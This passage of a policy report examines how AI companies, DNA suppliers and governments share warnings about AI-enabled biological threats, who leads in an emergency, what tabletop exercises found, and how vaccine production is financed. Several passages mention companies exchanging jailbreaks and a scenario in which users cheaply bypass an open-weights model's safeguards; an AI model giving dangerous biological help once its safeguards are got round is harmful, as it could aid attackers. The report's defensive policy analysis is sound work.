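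Faster reports can be less accurate. The Forum also cautions that reports will be unreliable if deadlines are set as though companies have already found the cause of an incident. A better arrangement would let a company send a short, provisional warning within hours and correct it later. Recipients would have to act on corrections as well as warnings, or an innocent scientist might remain under suspicion at every company that received the original warning. Deciding how long to keep information is similarly difficult, since investigators may need months of records to recognise a slow project, but a mistaken flag shouldn't count against someone for years.

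Several clauses deal with legal risk. Privacy terms should limit personal data to what the recipient needs. Trade-secret terms should make clear that sharing a method does not give the recipient a right to exploit it. Antitrust terms matter because competing suppliers that agree to refuse a customer could be accused of an illegal boycott. Each supplier should therefore make its own decision after receiving a warning.

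Liability is harder to settle by contract. Two companies can promise not to sue each other, but only legislation can take away a customer's right to sue over a false accusation or an unlawful disclosure. Once a company sends material to a US federal agency, journalists and competitors can request it under freedom-of-information law. That law already exempts confidential business information, but an explicit exemption for this material would save the company from arguing about what qualifies.

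Biology adds the problem of information hazards, which are true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. A list of prompts that extracted dangerous advice from a model would help a defender fix it, but would also help an attacker get the same advice. Under an agreement, participants can reduce this danger by sending a general warning to many companies and the technical details to only a few people. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a preprint from RAND's Meselson Center, offers a toolkit for decisions about disclosing such information. Participants would need to agree before a crisis on how to make these decisions, because a long debate about disclosure would use up the time the warning was meant to save.

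### The channels that exist

The Frontier Model Forum runs the most developed channel between AI companies. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, threats to those models, and capabilities, including biological ones, that could cause large-scale harm. The six participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive for nine safety or security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents.

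By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biological questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The update reports concrete improvements at member companies but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge their size.

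The Forum defines a threat as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. That would probably cover an operator who evades a regional ban, but it might not cover a paying customer who openly asks for help with a worrying toxin. The agreement doesn't include DNA suppliers or government agencies, although the Forum plans to try sharing information with other AI companies and is exploring exchanges with governments.

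The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with AI companies that focus on testing models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI reached theirs in 2024, and that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models.

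Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do when its filters fail. Experts from several agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. These arrangements would help a government that suspects a model has a dangerous capability, but they would help much less with a suspected plot because the agreements, as NIST describes them, cover how models behave and not who uses them.

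The Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center (BIO-ISAC) works mainly on cybersecurity, although its name suggests a place to share biological warnings. MTEC's *Bioeconomy Information Sharing and Analysis Center* describes a non-profit through which life-science organisations exchange cyber-threat intelligence and coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. It also has a link to law enforcement through the partnership that BIO-ISAC (2022) announced with the New York branch of InfraGard. Infosecurity Magazine's *BIO-ISAC Partners with NY Metro* describes InfraGard as a partnership between the FBI and the private sector.

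BIO-ISAC could warn laboratories that hackers had tampered with DNA-making machines. A suspicious DNA order placed through a supplier's website involves no hacking, so it seems to fall outside BIO-ISAC's usual work. Food Safety Magazine's *A Biosurveillance Ecosystem for Food Safety and National Resilience* proposes expanding BIO-ISAC's mission to support monitoring for biological threats, which suggests that its current role is narrower.

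The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) provides legal protections that a contract can't. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists these protections. Companies that share qualifying data are exempt from antitrust liability and protected from claims over monitoring their own systems or disclosing personal information related to a cyber threat. The shared material is exempt from freedom-of-information laws, and companies keep their trade-secret rights and legal privilege.

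| Clause | Forum agreement | CAISI agreements | BIO-ISAC | 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What participants share | Flaws in AI models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities | Models for testing, and findings about them | Cyber threats and software flaws in the life sciences | Cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures |
| Who receives it | Six AI companies | Government testers and the developer concerned | Life-science organisations | Companies and governments |
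| Permitted use | Nine safety and security purposes | Testing, research and product improvements | Cyber defence | Mainly cybersecurity |
| Privacy and liability | Contract between members | Terms not in the public announcement | 2015 Act, for qualifying data | Protection in law |
| Trade secrets | Legal and technical safeguards | Terms not in the public announcement | 2015 Act, for qualifying data | Sharing does not waive protection |
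| Antitrust | Compliance measures, but no general exemption | Less of a concern, since developers deal with the government | 2015 Act, for qualifying data | Exemption for qualifying data |
| Public records | No government recipient | General exemption for confidential business information | 2015 Act, for qualifying data | Specific exemption |
| Information hazards | Confidential exchange among members | Classified testing available | Coordinated disclosure of flaws | No special rules for biology |

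Neither the Forum nor NIST has published a deadline for passing on an urgent warning or a limit on how long recipients may keep it. The 2015 Act sets no deadline for companies either, because sharing under it is voluntary.

### Why a biological warning may fall outside the 2015 Act

The Act protects only information that qualifies as a cyber-threat indicator or a defensive measure, as Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) explains. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat roughly as an action on or through a computer system that could lead to unauthorised harm to that system or the information in it. Stealing an AI model's files clearly fits this definition, but using one's own account and bank card to order DNA for a toxin does not, however dangerous the order.

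Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The Act covers methods of defeating a security control, and a developer could argue that a safety filter counts as one. But the filter is meant to stop dangerous knowledge from reaching a laboratory, not to protect the computer from damage. A cautious lawyer might let the company share the technique but withhold the user's identity and the biological details, which another company would need to recognise the same person.

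Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) stresses that the Act applies "notwithstanding any other provisions of law", so companies can share qualifying data without checking every other statute for a conflict. If biological data does not qualify, those other statutes still apply. One of them is the Stored Communications Act, whose emergency exception would let an AI developer give the contents of a conversation to a government body but not to a DNA supplier.

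The Act lets federal agencies use shared data for cybersecurity purposes and to respond to a specific threat of death or serious injury, including one from a weapon of mass destruction. An agency could therefore use a properly shared cyber indicator in a biological investigation, but this permission does not expand what a company may share. Perkins Coie's description of the Act could cause confusion because it says agencies may use the data only for cybersecurity purposes.

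Congress could write a similar law for biological threats, but the indicators would be harder to define. A cyber indicator is often a piece of malicious code or an internet address that reveals little about an innocent person, while a biological indicator may be a named scientist's unpublished research. A broad reporting duty would cause problems for innocent scientists, so lawmakers might start with refused DNA orders and proven methods of evading safeguards.

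Even the cyber protections may not last. The original Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress let it lapse twice before extending it to September 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill whose section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

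The Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill by early November, after a procedural vote failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has also held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free-speech concerns. Section 1706 would add a definition of AI, but the Act would remain a cybersecurity law, so renewing it would not by itself protect warnings about biological threats.

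It is unclear how much companies depend on these protections. Wiley Rein credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into US telecommunications networks. Companies and agencies contained the intruders and shared information with 80 other countries. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the Act's lapse in autumn 2025 seems to have had limited effect on sharing. Companies with established contacts may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law soon. A DNA supplier without such contacts might be far more cautious about sending its first warning.

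### The proposed AI Threat Fusion Center

Governments also hold information that companies need. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that AI developers need biological threat information to build useful safeguards, while agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand them. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among priorities for AI security and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The ranking covers AI security in general, not biology. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that could profit from some of its recommendations.

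Rebecca Hersman, a GovAI researcher who previously directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has proposed a permanent body for this exchange, called an AI Threat Fusion Center, in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). She wrote in July, a month after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and argued that officials and companies had been improvising without an agreed set of facts.

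President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 could help establish agreements for sharing sensitive information. According to Hersman, it promotes faster government adoption of AI and the protection of AI systems against foreign threats. It also gives agencies 120 days to build partnerships with companies on threat intelligence, joint testing, staff vetting and data-centre security. If that period began on the memorandum's date, it ended on 3 October. The memorandum does not specifically order a classified centre for sharing threat information, and Hersman considers its approach too focused on cybersecurity and too reliant on temporary arrangements.

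Her centre would begin with biological risks. For example, if an intelligence agency learned that a foreign group was looking for help with a particular kind of toxin, analysts at the centre would prepare a less secret version of the report that left out the sources. Security-cleared staff at AI companies could then look for similar requests, adjust their classifiers and send back what they found. The centre would combine the replies, test models against the threat and warn other participants.

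Companies would share suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and answers, and findings about model capabilities, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. Company and government representatives would jointly govern the centre. Hersman also proposes firewalls against using the data for regulatory punishment or law enforcement, and legal protection for companies that share in good faith.

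These limits respond to the fear that the centre would become a means of surveillance, but they also make it harder for the centre to combine warnings. An analyst who receives no names or account details may not realise that a suspicious AI user and a customer whose DNA order was refused are the same person. Even without a name, the prompts might identify a scientist working in a small field.

Technology may ease this conflict. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* reports that experts at a meeting held by RAND and NTI, a US non-profit, favoured privacy-preserving exchanges between the AI and biosecurity communities. Companies could, for instance, use a shared secret key to turn identifiers such as payment details into codes. A neutral operator could then look for codes that appeared on two companies' lists without seeing the identifiers. This method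 would miss an attacker who used different identities with each company, and it could link innocent colleagues who shared a university payment card.

The firewall against law enforcement needs a clear exception. If analysts believed someone was preparing an attack, they would have to tell the FBI quickly. Hersman wants the centre to transmit warnings in a crisis but does not explain how it would do so without breaching the firewall. The rules could let analysts give information to the FBI only when there is credible evidence of a danger to life, and require them to keep a written record for later review. The centre should not choose which users' messages a company searches, because US courts can treat a company that searches at the government's direction as a government agent, and the search would then normally need a warrant.

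Leaks are a serious concern because the centre would hold working jailbreaks, dangerous biological findings and secret intelligence. Hersman would limit access to a small group of US citizens with security clearances, with one-time briefings for others when necessary. That would reduce the number of people who could leak the material, but it would exclude many of the engineers who have to repair the models. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* supports two-way sharing between government and companies, but accepts that some intelligence may be too sensitive to share because it could reveal its sources.

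Companies also face legal risks even when they share information carefully. Hersman notes that a laboratory can face civil penalties or criminal liability under export law for sharing controlled weapons-related findings, so staying silent may be safer. The centre would not remove that risk, and she accepts that Congress may need to act. To reduce antitrust concerns, she suggests that companies send anonymised data to the centre instead of to one another. The DPA's voluntary agreements might offer a separate antitrust defence.

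A new centre might also duplicate existing work. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence become the federal hub for information on AI risk, working with CAISI. The president's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share information on security threats, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, and the Treasury has Gold Eagle, a clearing house for finding and repairing software flaws. In the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's director urged Congress to build on existing mechanisms.

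Hersman replies that her centre would fill a gap in classified sharing, particularly on biological threats. The gap seems real, because none of the four existing channels regularly combines secret intelligence with information on AI misuse and DNA orders, but it is less clear that filling it requires a new organisation. CAISI already has relationships with developers and access to classified testing, so giving it or an intelligence office more staff and legal authority might be quicker. The case for Hersman's centre would be stronger if those agencies could not accept outside governance or could not keep the information from regulators.

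Large companies would probably find it easiest to join. They can pay for secure offices and spare staff for long security checks, and some of the incentives Hersman proposes, such as protection from liability and export penalties, could give members an advantage over firms outside. Company representatives in the governing body might also influence which risks get attention. A small DNA supplier or a university group that releases an open-source biological tool could remain outside, even though an attacker might prefer those providers.

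An unclassified service alongside the centre could give smaller organisations the warnings they need without requiring them to get security clearances. MITRE's *Maintaining US Leadership in Advanced Biotechnology* (2022) proposed an independent partnership for the biological economy, modelled on a programme for sharing aviation safety data that MITRE manages, so MITRE had an institutional interest in the model. Such a partnership could warn a DNA supplier about a screening weakness without revealing which company found it or what intelligence prompted the search.

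## Who takes charge, and what exercises have found

Once US officials conclude from a warning that the danger is real, they have to decide whether to declare an emergency and which agency will lead. Companies need to know both, because a declaration can change which products they may supply and how the government can help, and knowing which agency leads helps them decide whose requests to answer first.

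### Declaring an emergency

Four kinds of declaration matter most in a biological crisis.

| Declaration | Who makes it | What it unlocks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency (Public Health Service Act, section 319) | The health secretary | Emergency grants and contracts, relaxed reporting deadlines, temporary reassignment of some state health staff | 90 days, renewable |
| National emergency (National Emergencies Act) | The president | Powers in other laws, which the president must name | One year, renewable |
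| Emergency under the Stafford Act | The president, usually at a governor's request | Federal money and help for states, coordinated by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | No fixed limit |
| Emergency use declaration (Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 564) | The health secretary, after a finding by the health, defence or homeland security secretary | Permission for regulators to authorise unapproved vaccines, treatments and tests | Until the secretary ends it |

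The health secretary can declare a public health emergency without the president's approval. Section 319 covers bioterrorist attacks as well as outbreaks, and the secretary does not have to know who caused an outbreak or whether AI played any part. The declaration also lets the secretary use a dedicated fund, but Congress has rarely put much money in it.

Some powers require two declarations. During COVID-19, the health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020 but could not waive certain Medicare and Medicaid rules for hospitals until the president declared a national emergency on 13 March.

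If a dangerous capability is found before anyone is ill, declaring a national emergency is the more likely route, because the National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency. If the threat came largely from abroad, the president could use sanctions powers against a foreign group or a company helping it. Emergency use authorisation can also start early, because a significant potential for an attack is enough.

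None of the four declarations by itself requires an AI developer to do anything. The government can currently issue priority orders under the Defense Production Act without any of them, and the health secretary uses a separate declaration to protect makers of medical countermeasures from lawsuits.

### Which agency leads

By law, the Department of Health and Human Services leads the federal public health and medical response. The attorney general is responsible for investigating terrorist crimes, normally through the FBI. FEMA coordinates wider help to the states. State governors and health officials hold many of the powers to close premises or isolate patients.

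These roles overlap in an attack. A patient's sample helps doctors choose a treatment and may also be evidence in a trial. The FBI could ask a DNA supplier about a customer while health officials ask about the sequence that customer ordered, because they need it to develop a test. Leadership can also change during a crisis. In March 2020, FEMA took over coordination of the federal COVID-19 response from the Department of Health and Human Services.

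No statute puts one agency in charge of an AI emergency. In a major cyber incident, a 2016 presidential directive has the FBI pursue the attackers, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency help the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supply intelligence. That arrangement, like the 2015 information-sharing Act, suits the theft of a model better than its misuse by a paying customer. CAISI could test the model but has no general power to order changes.

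In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for gaps by following imagined emergencies from detection to response. In their biological scenario, a company publishes a model's weights, and within months users find an inexpensive way around its safeguards. Some employees had worried about this beforehand, but their concerns might never have reached the government. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not understand why it was serious. Even if everyone eventually agreed that it was serious, nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

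They recommend a hotline staffed by people who understand AI threats, regular interviews with AI developers' employees, written response plans with agreed triggers, and drills. They also want a dedicated AI emergency office and a clearer division of responsibilities between agencies. They based these recommendations on hypothetical scenarios rather than a real response, and some details are out of date. For example, the federal reporting requirements they discuss came from an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

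### Britain and China

In Britain, each kind of emergency normally has a lead government department, and ministers coordinate through COBR, the Cabinet Office's crisis committee. Ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, subject to Parliament's approval.

The national risk register covers pandemics and biological attacks, but it treats AI as a chronic risk, or long-term pressure, rather than a possible source of sudden crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticises the assessment behind the register for leaving out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated annual likelihood below one in 100,000. Officials could easily exclude an unprecedented AI threat on either ground.

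Britain also runs a National Capabilities Assessment, which examines whether the government could do what an emergency would require. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team challenged its conclusions. The Cabinet Office led the assessment, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

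China has gone further in naming AI as a source of emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidance for companies that offer generative AI services sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and follows the four phases of China's emergency response law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

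Most of these measures deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures, and Zhang and colleagues consider preparation for catastrophes underdeveloped. They propose that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards at set thresholds. These requirements would help prevent an emergency but would not settle how health officials and AI regulators should work together once people were ill.

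### The Munich exercise

In February 2025, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Munich Security Conference brought together 14 senior figures to discuss a fictional attack. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) lists two participants from the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, including its chief executive, along with specialists in vaccines, security and AI policy. No participant came from a company that trains leading general-purpose AI models.

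The story has three stages. In July 2026, an unusual virus appears in several cities of a fictional country and has already reached 12 others. By August, investigators have identified an extremist group that engineered the virus with biological design tools and posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy supplies, including synthetic DNA. A year later, the world has recorded over 850 million cases and 60 million deaths, and vaccine distribution is beginning.

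The casualty figures were part of the scenario and predict nothing. They came from a mathematical model whose inputs the organisers chose. Each infected person initially infected 2.4 others on average, a number based on outbreaks of a related natural virus. After 30 days, masks and distancing cut transmission by 40%:

2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44

Each case still led to more than one new case, so the epidemic kept growing. If the organisers had assumed a 60% cut instead, the result would have been:

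2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96

At that rate the outbreak would have shrunk. The model also assumed that one infected person in ten would become severely paralysed, and that everyone who needed a ventilator but didn't get one would die. If one in twenty had become severely paralysed instead, the same number of infections would have caused at most about half as many deaths.

In the first two stages, participants discussed how the group had used the tools and what made the tools risky. In the third, they acted as an international commission of inquiry and considered six ways to prevent future misuse. They judged how likely each was to work, how feasible it was and how much it would hold back useful science, then recommended adopting, rejecting or further exploring it.

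Participants rated managed access, which resembles AI developers' trusted access programmes, most highly. They expected it to be moderately to highly effective, and thought it practical and unlikely to impede research if designed well. They also supported incentives, such as making research grants conditional on following biosecurity rules. Built-in screening of a tool's outputs seemed promising to them but technically immature. They thought codes of conduct would be easy to introduce but doubted these would stop a determined attacker. Participants disagreed sharply about punishments. Controls on training data had the least support, partly because so much biological data is already public.

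None of the participants wanted to wait and see. They found the attack plausible and thought existing bodies, including the Biological Weapons Convention, lacked the expertise and speed to deal with AI. They wanted an international forum on the subject but had little interest in a new treaty regime. Some also pointed out that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

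The agreement is useful evidence of what a group of experienced people would support, but weak evidence of how likely such an attack is, because the organisers invited the participants and wrote a scenario in which the attack succeeded. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* calls the scenario "a plausible near-term risk", a judgement based on the participants' expertise rather than on anything the exercise measured.

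The story also removed several hard decisions. The DNA suppliers had already filled the group's orders, and investigators identified the culprits within about four weeks. Nobody had to decide whether to report a suspicious customer while the evidence was still unclear.

### A hacked vaccine maker

In May 2023, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and BIO-ISAC gathered several dozen specialists for an earlier two-day exercise centred on a company. The scenario did not involve AI misuse, so it is only an analogy for an AI-enabled crisis.

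*Going Viral* (Ratcliff, Sage and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional scenario in which Nipah virus breaks out in the United States and one company has the only available vaccine. Soon after regulators authorise the vaccine, a rumour spreads that it harms Hispanic people. Leaked trial data seems to confirm the rumour, and the company says nothing. Researchers then disclose a security flaw in a model of DNA sequencer that the company used, and regulators pause vaccination. Investigators eventually find that hackers had broken into the company's systems and altered its databases.

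Most participants did not recognise the cyberattack until the organisers revealed it in the fifth of six episodes. The organisers had also planted a sequencer flaw as a false lead. Many participants called for vaccination to stop after learning of the flaw, although there was no evidence that anyone had tampered with the company's own machines.

Something similar could happen if investigators found that a suspect had used an AI model. Officials could overreact before they knew whether the model had given crucial help or answered a few harmless questions. They might restrict a service that hospitals and vaccine researchers were using in the response.

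Participants in the exercise also could not agree which agency should check leaked company data or regulate the security of laboratory equipment. Ratcliff and colleagues concluded that most of the necessary legal powers existed, but that agencies assumed someone else would use them or passed the problem along. Some participants from defence and intelligence bodies felt sidelined because they believed the law prevented them from helping until investigators confirmed that the attack came from abroad.

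The organisers wrote the story so that the company's silence and its delay in bringing in the FBI made the crisis worse. Participants could say what the company should have done, but their choices did not change what happened next, and nobody scored them. The exercise therefore could not show whether an earlier public statement would have kept more people willing to take the vaccine.

### The 2024 exercise on AI security

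The third exercise included AI companies but no biological threat. In June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which shares its initials with the 2015 information-sharing Act) ran the federal government's first discussion exercise with companies on AI security incidents. CISA reported that more than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident involving an AI system. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency, but CISA named no health agency, DNA supplier or drug maker.

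According to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*, the 15 companies discussed what counts as an AI security incident, what information they should share, and how they and the government should work together. In Axios's *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, a CISA official said the exercise had helped the agency and the companies learn whom to contact. That result is modest, but valuable if an incident begins outside working hours.

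CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes how the agency then drafted a guide to cooperation and tested it in a second exercise with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The agency published the finished guide in January 2025. The guide's procedures could help coordinate a response to a stolen model, but the exercises' stated aims did not include deciding whether a user's biology questions were dangerous.

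### What the exercises can prove

The three exercises covered different company decisions and left some of the hardest untouched.

| Exercise | Company decisions it explored | Company decisions it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 2025 | Whether makers of biological design tools should limit access, screen outputs or adopt common rules | Reporting a suspect, preserving records, restricting a tool during an outbreak, agreeing terms for vaccine production |
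| Johns Hopkins, 2023 | When a vaccine maker should speak publicly, check its data and call investigators; who answers for insecure equipment | Any decision by an AI developer; whether to refuse a DNA order; whether rival manufacturers should share production |
| CISA, 2024 | What to tell the government and other companies about an attack on an AI system, and how to respond | Judging a biological threat, matching AI records with DNA orders, supplying medical countermeasures |

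A discussion can reveal a gap in knowledge quite convincingly. If experienced officials cannot say who would check a company's data in a fictional outbreak, that matters because they might face the same question in a real one. But the finding applies only to the participants, and another group might have known the answer. Hosts may also favour certain conclusions. BIO-ISAC helped to run the Johns Hopkins exercise, whose report recommends a larger role for BIO-ISAC.

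Discussions are much less informative about how companies would behave, because nobody in these exercises risked losing customers, being sued or seeing a share price fall. A participant who readily agrees to hand over records in a meeting might spend two days consulting lawyers in a real emergency. None of the three exercises compared trained and untrained participants, so they also cannot show that such training improves a response.

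Agencies could learn more from practical drills. For example, the FBI could send an AI developer an unannounced mock request to preserve an account and measure how long the request takes to reach someone with the authority to agree. It could also send a matching request to a DNA supplier and check whether staff at the two companies can tell that both requests concern the same customer. Repeating the drill after any problems are fixed would show whether the fixes worked.

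### Rating capabilities against many scenarios

Even a realistic drill covers only one scenario. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues proposed a way round this limit, based on capability-based planning, which defence and emergency planners already use. Planners imagine many different crises and ask what the government would have to be able to do in each, rather than trying to predict the most likely one.

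The method starts with four classes of crisis: AI used in biological harm, AI used in cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and extreme concentration of power. Planners vary three features within each class. For biological crises, these are whether someone intended the harm, whether the people involved were authorised to use the AI capability for that purpose, and whether access to it was concentrated or widespread. Each feature has two possible values, which gives eight combinations, so the scenarios include accidents and authorised research as well as terrorism.

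A capability consists of an action and its target, such as containing a deployed AI model. Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability in each scenario:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a generally competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then score each capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3. Planners choose a rule for turning the ratings into priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is needed, its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are no more than 2. Its priority is the share of scenarios in which it counts.

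Cutting off access to a model is one example, using invented ratings. When a plotter depends on a model that runs on its developer's servers, this capability might score 3 for effectiveness and 2 for side effects, so it counts. When the plotter has downloaded the model, effectiveness falls to 1 and the capability doesn't count. If these were the only two scenarios, it would count in half of them, so its priority would be 50%.

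The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the research team supplied all the ratings, at most two per capability. In most cases, the raters thought a government could not improvise the capability in time. Biological crises looked easier than some others. The government needed something it could not improvise in 38% of the pairings between a capability and a biological scenario, compared with 62% for loss-of-control scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the difference to existing institutions.

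That relatively good result for biology may not hold in practice, because the raters assumed a competent government and did not examine a real one. The officials at Johns Hopkins also had existing institutions, but could not tell which institution should act.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most ranking rules. The order changed when the team counted only capabilities that could decisively alter a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed model met it in 32%. Coordination is useful in many crises but seldom ends one alone. The team does not put much weight on the exact ranking. A full version would need ratings for well over 1,800 pairs of capabilities and scenarios, preferably from several outside experts.

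Its most practical recommendation is that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance and check that its contacts with companies and foreign regulators work. This would cost little, and the confusion in the Johns Hopkins exercise is independent evidence for it. In an AI-enabled biosecurity crisis, a health agency should probably lead, with support from the FBI and an AI agency. The plan would also have to name the official who decides when these agencies disagree, for instance when health officials want to warn the public about a virus and the FBI wants to keep it secret for another day to find the suspect.

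## Paying companies to make vaccines, tests and treatments quickly

Whichever agency leads the response will need vaccines, tests and treatments that only private companies can make in large quantities. Companies have little commercial reason to prepare for an attack that may never come, or to start mass production before anyone knows whether a product works. Governments therefore pay companies to take these risks, or take on some of the risk themselves.

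An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows the size of the problem. Suppose it costs a company $200 million a year to keep a vaccine factory ready, and each year there is a 5% chance of an emergency in which the company would sell $1 billion worth of doses. Its expected sales each year are:

0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million

The company would lose $150 million in an average year, and a government that wants the factory kept ready has to cover that loss. In practice the loss would be larger, because the company must pay to make the doses out of the $1 billion in revenue. If production cost $400 million, the expected gain would fall to $30 million and the average annual loss would grow to $170 million.

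The company's average return also doesn't reflect its risk. If the chance of an emergency is 5% each year, there is a 60% chance of none in ten years, and by then the company would have spent $2 billion and sold nothing. It could recover some of this money by making ordinary products in the factory, but the government would then need the right to interrupt that work in an emergency.

Six tools deal with different parts of this problem.

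| Tool | Who loses if the product fails | Who loses if nobody needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved factory capacity | The government, unless another product can use the space | The government, which has paid the fee |
| Advance purchase | The company, if the buyer pays only for authorised doses; the buyer, for any deposit | The buyer, for doses it has firmly ordered |
| Development contract | The government, for what it has paid; the company, for its own share | Mostly the company, unless the government has also agreed to buy |
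| DPA Title III finance | The government, for grants and guaranteed loans; the company, for its own investment | The company, unless it has a purchase commitment |
| Voluntary agreement | Each company, for its own costs | Each company, for its own costs |
| PREP Act protection | The company, for its investment; injured users, for much of the harm | The company, because the Act pays for nothing |

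### Reserved factory capacity

Under a capacity contract, a government pays a manufacturer to keep production lines, staff and materials available. In 2023, the European Commission signed contracts to reserve capacity for up to 325 million vaccine doses a year, for about €160 million a year. That is roughly €0.49 per potential dose, which is cheap if the factories work when a government needs them.

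In the best-known American case, the factory did not work. In 2012, the Department of Health and Human Services chose Emergent BioSolutions to run one of three emergency manufacturing centres. In mid-2020, it gave Emergent an order worth about $628 million, mostly to reserve space at the company's Baltimore plant. The government then arranged for the plant to make both the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines.

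Officials knew the plant was a risk. An adviser to the government's vaccine programme warned in June 2020 that Emergent had too few trained staff and would need close monitoring. In early 2021, material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and about 15 million doses' worth had to be discarded. Production stopped in April after regulators inspected the plant, and resumed in late July. Congressional investigators concluded in 2022 that quality failures had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of material. They also accused Emergent of hiding problems from inspectors, which the company denied.

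The government had paid for space in a plant, and it carried most of the loss when the plant could not produce safe doses. Emergent gave up about $180 million in future income when the two sides ended the contract in November 2021. A better contract would make part of the yearly fee depend on passing inspections and producing trial batches. It would also spread the work over several plants that can each make the same product, since a second plant is otherwise of little use.

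### Advance purchase

In an advance purchase agreement, a buyer commits to a product before regulators have approved it. If the buyer promises to pay only for authorised doses, the company carries the risk of failure, but a deposit moves some of that risk to the buyer. The buyer also needs terms for late delivery, as the European Union discovered in 2021.

In August 2020, the EU ordered 300 million doses from AstraZeneca, with an option on 100 million more, and agreed to pay €336 million in advance. In the contract, AstraZeneca promised to use its "best reasonable efforts" to deliver on schedule. The European Commission expected about 120 million doses by the end of March 2021 but received about 30 million. AstraZeneca blamed low yields at its European suppliers and said it had promised only to try. The Commission replied that the contract also listed British factories, whose output had gone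 to Britain.

The Commission sued AstraZeneca in Brussels that April. In June, the court ordered the company to deliver 50 million more doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose. This was far less than the Commission had asked for, but the judge found that AstraZeneca should have used its British sites to supply the EU. Both sides claimed victory. They settled in September, and the last doses were due by March 2022.

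By the time of the ruling, the EU was getting most of its vaccine from other companies. The lawsuit could not have brought more doses in the worst months, because the factories could not make enough. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2022 that the EU had started buying later than Britain and the United States, had little leverage over supply problems, and had set up a task force on manufacturing only in February 2021.

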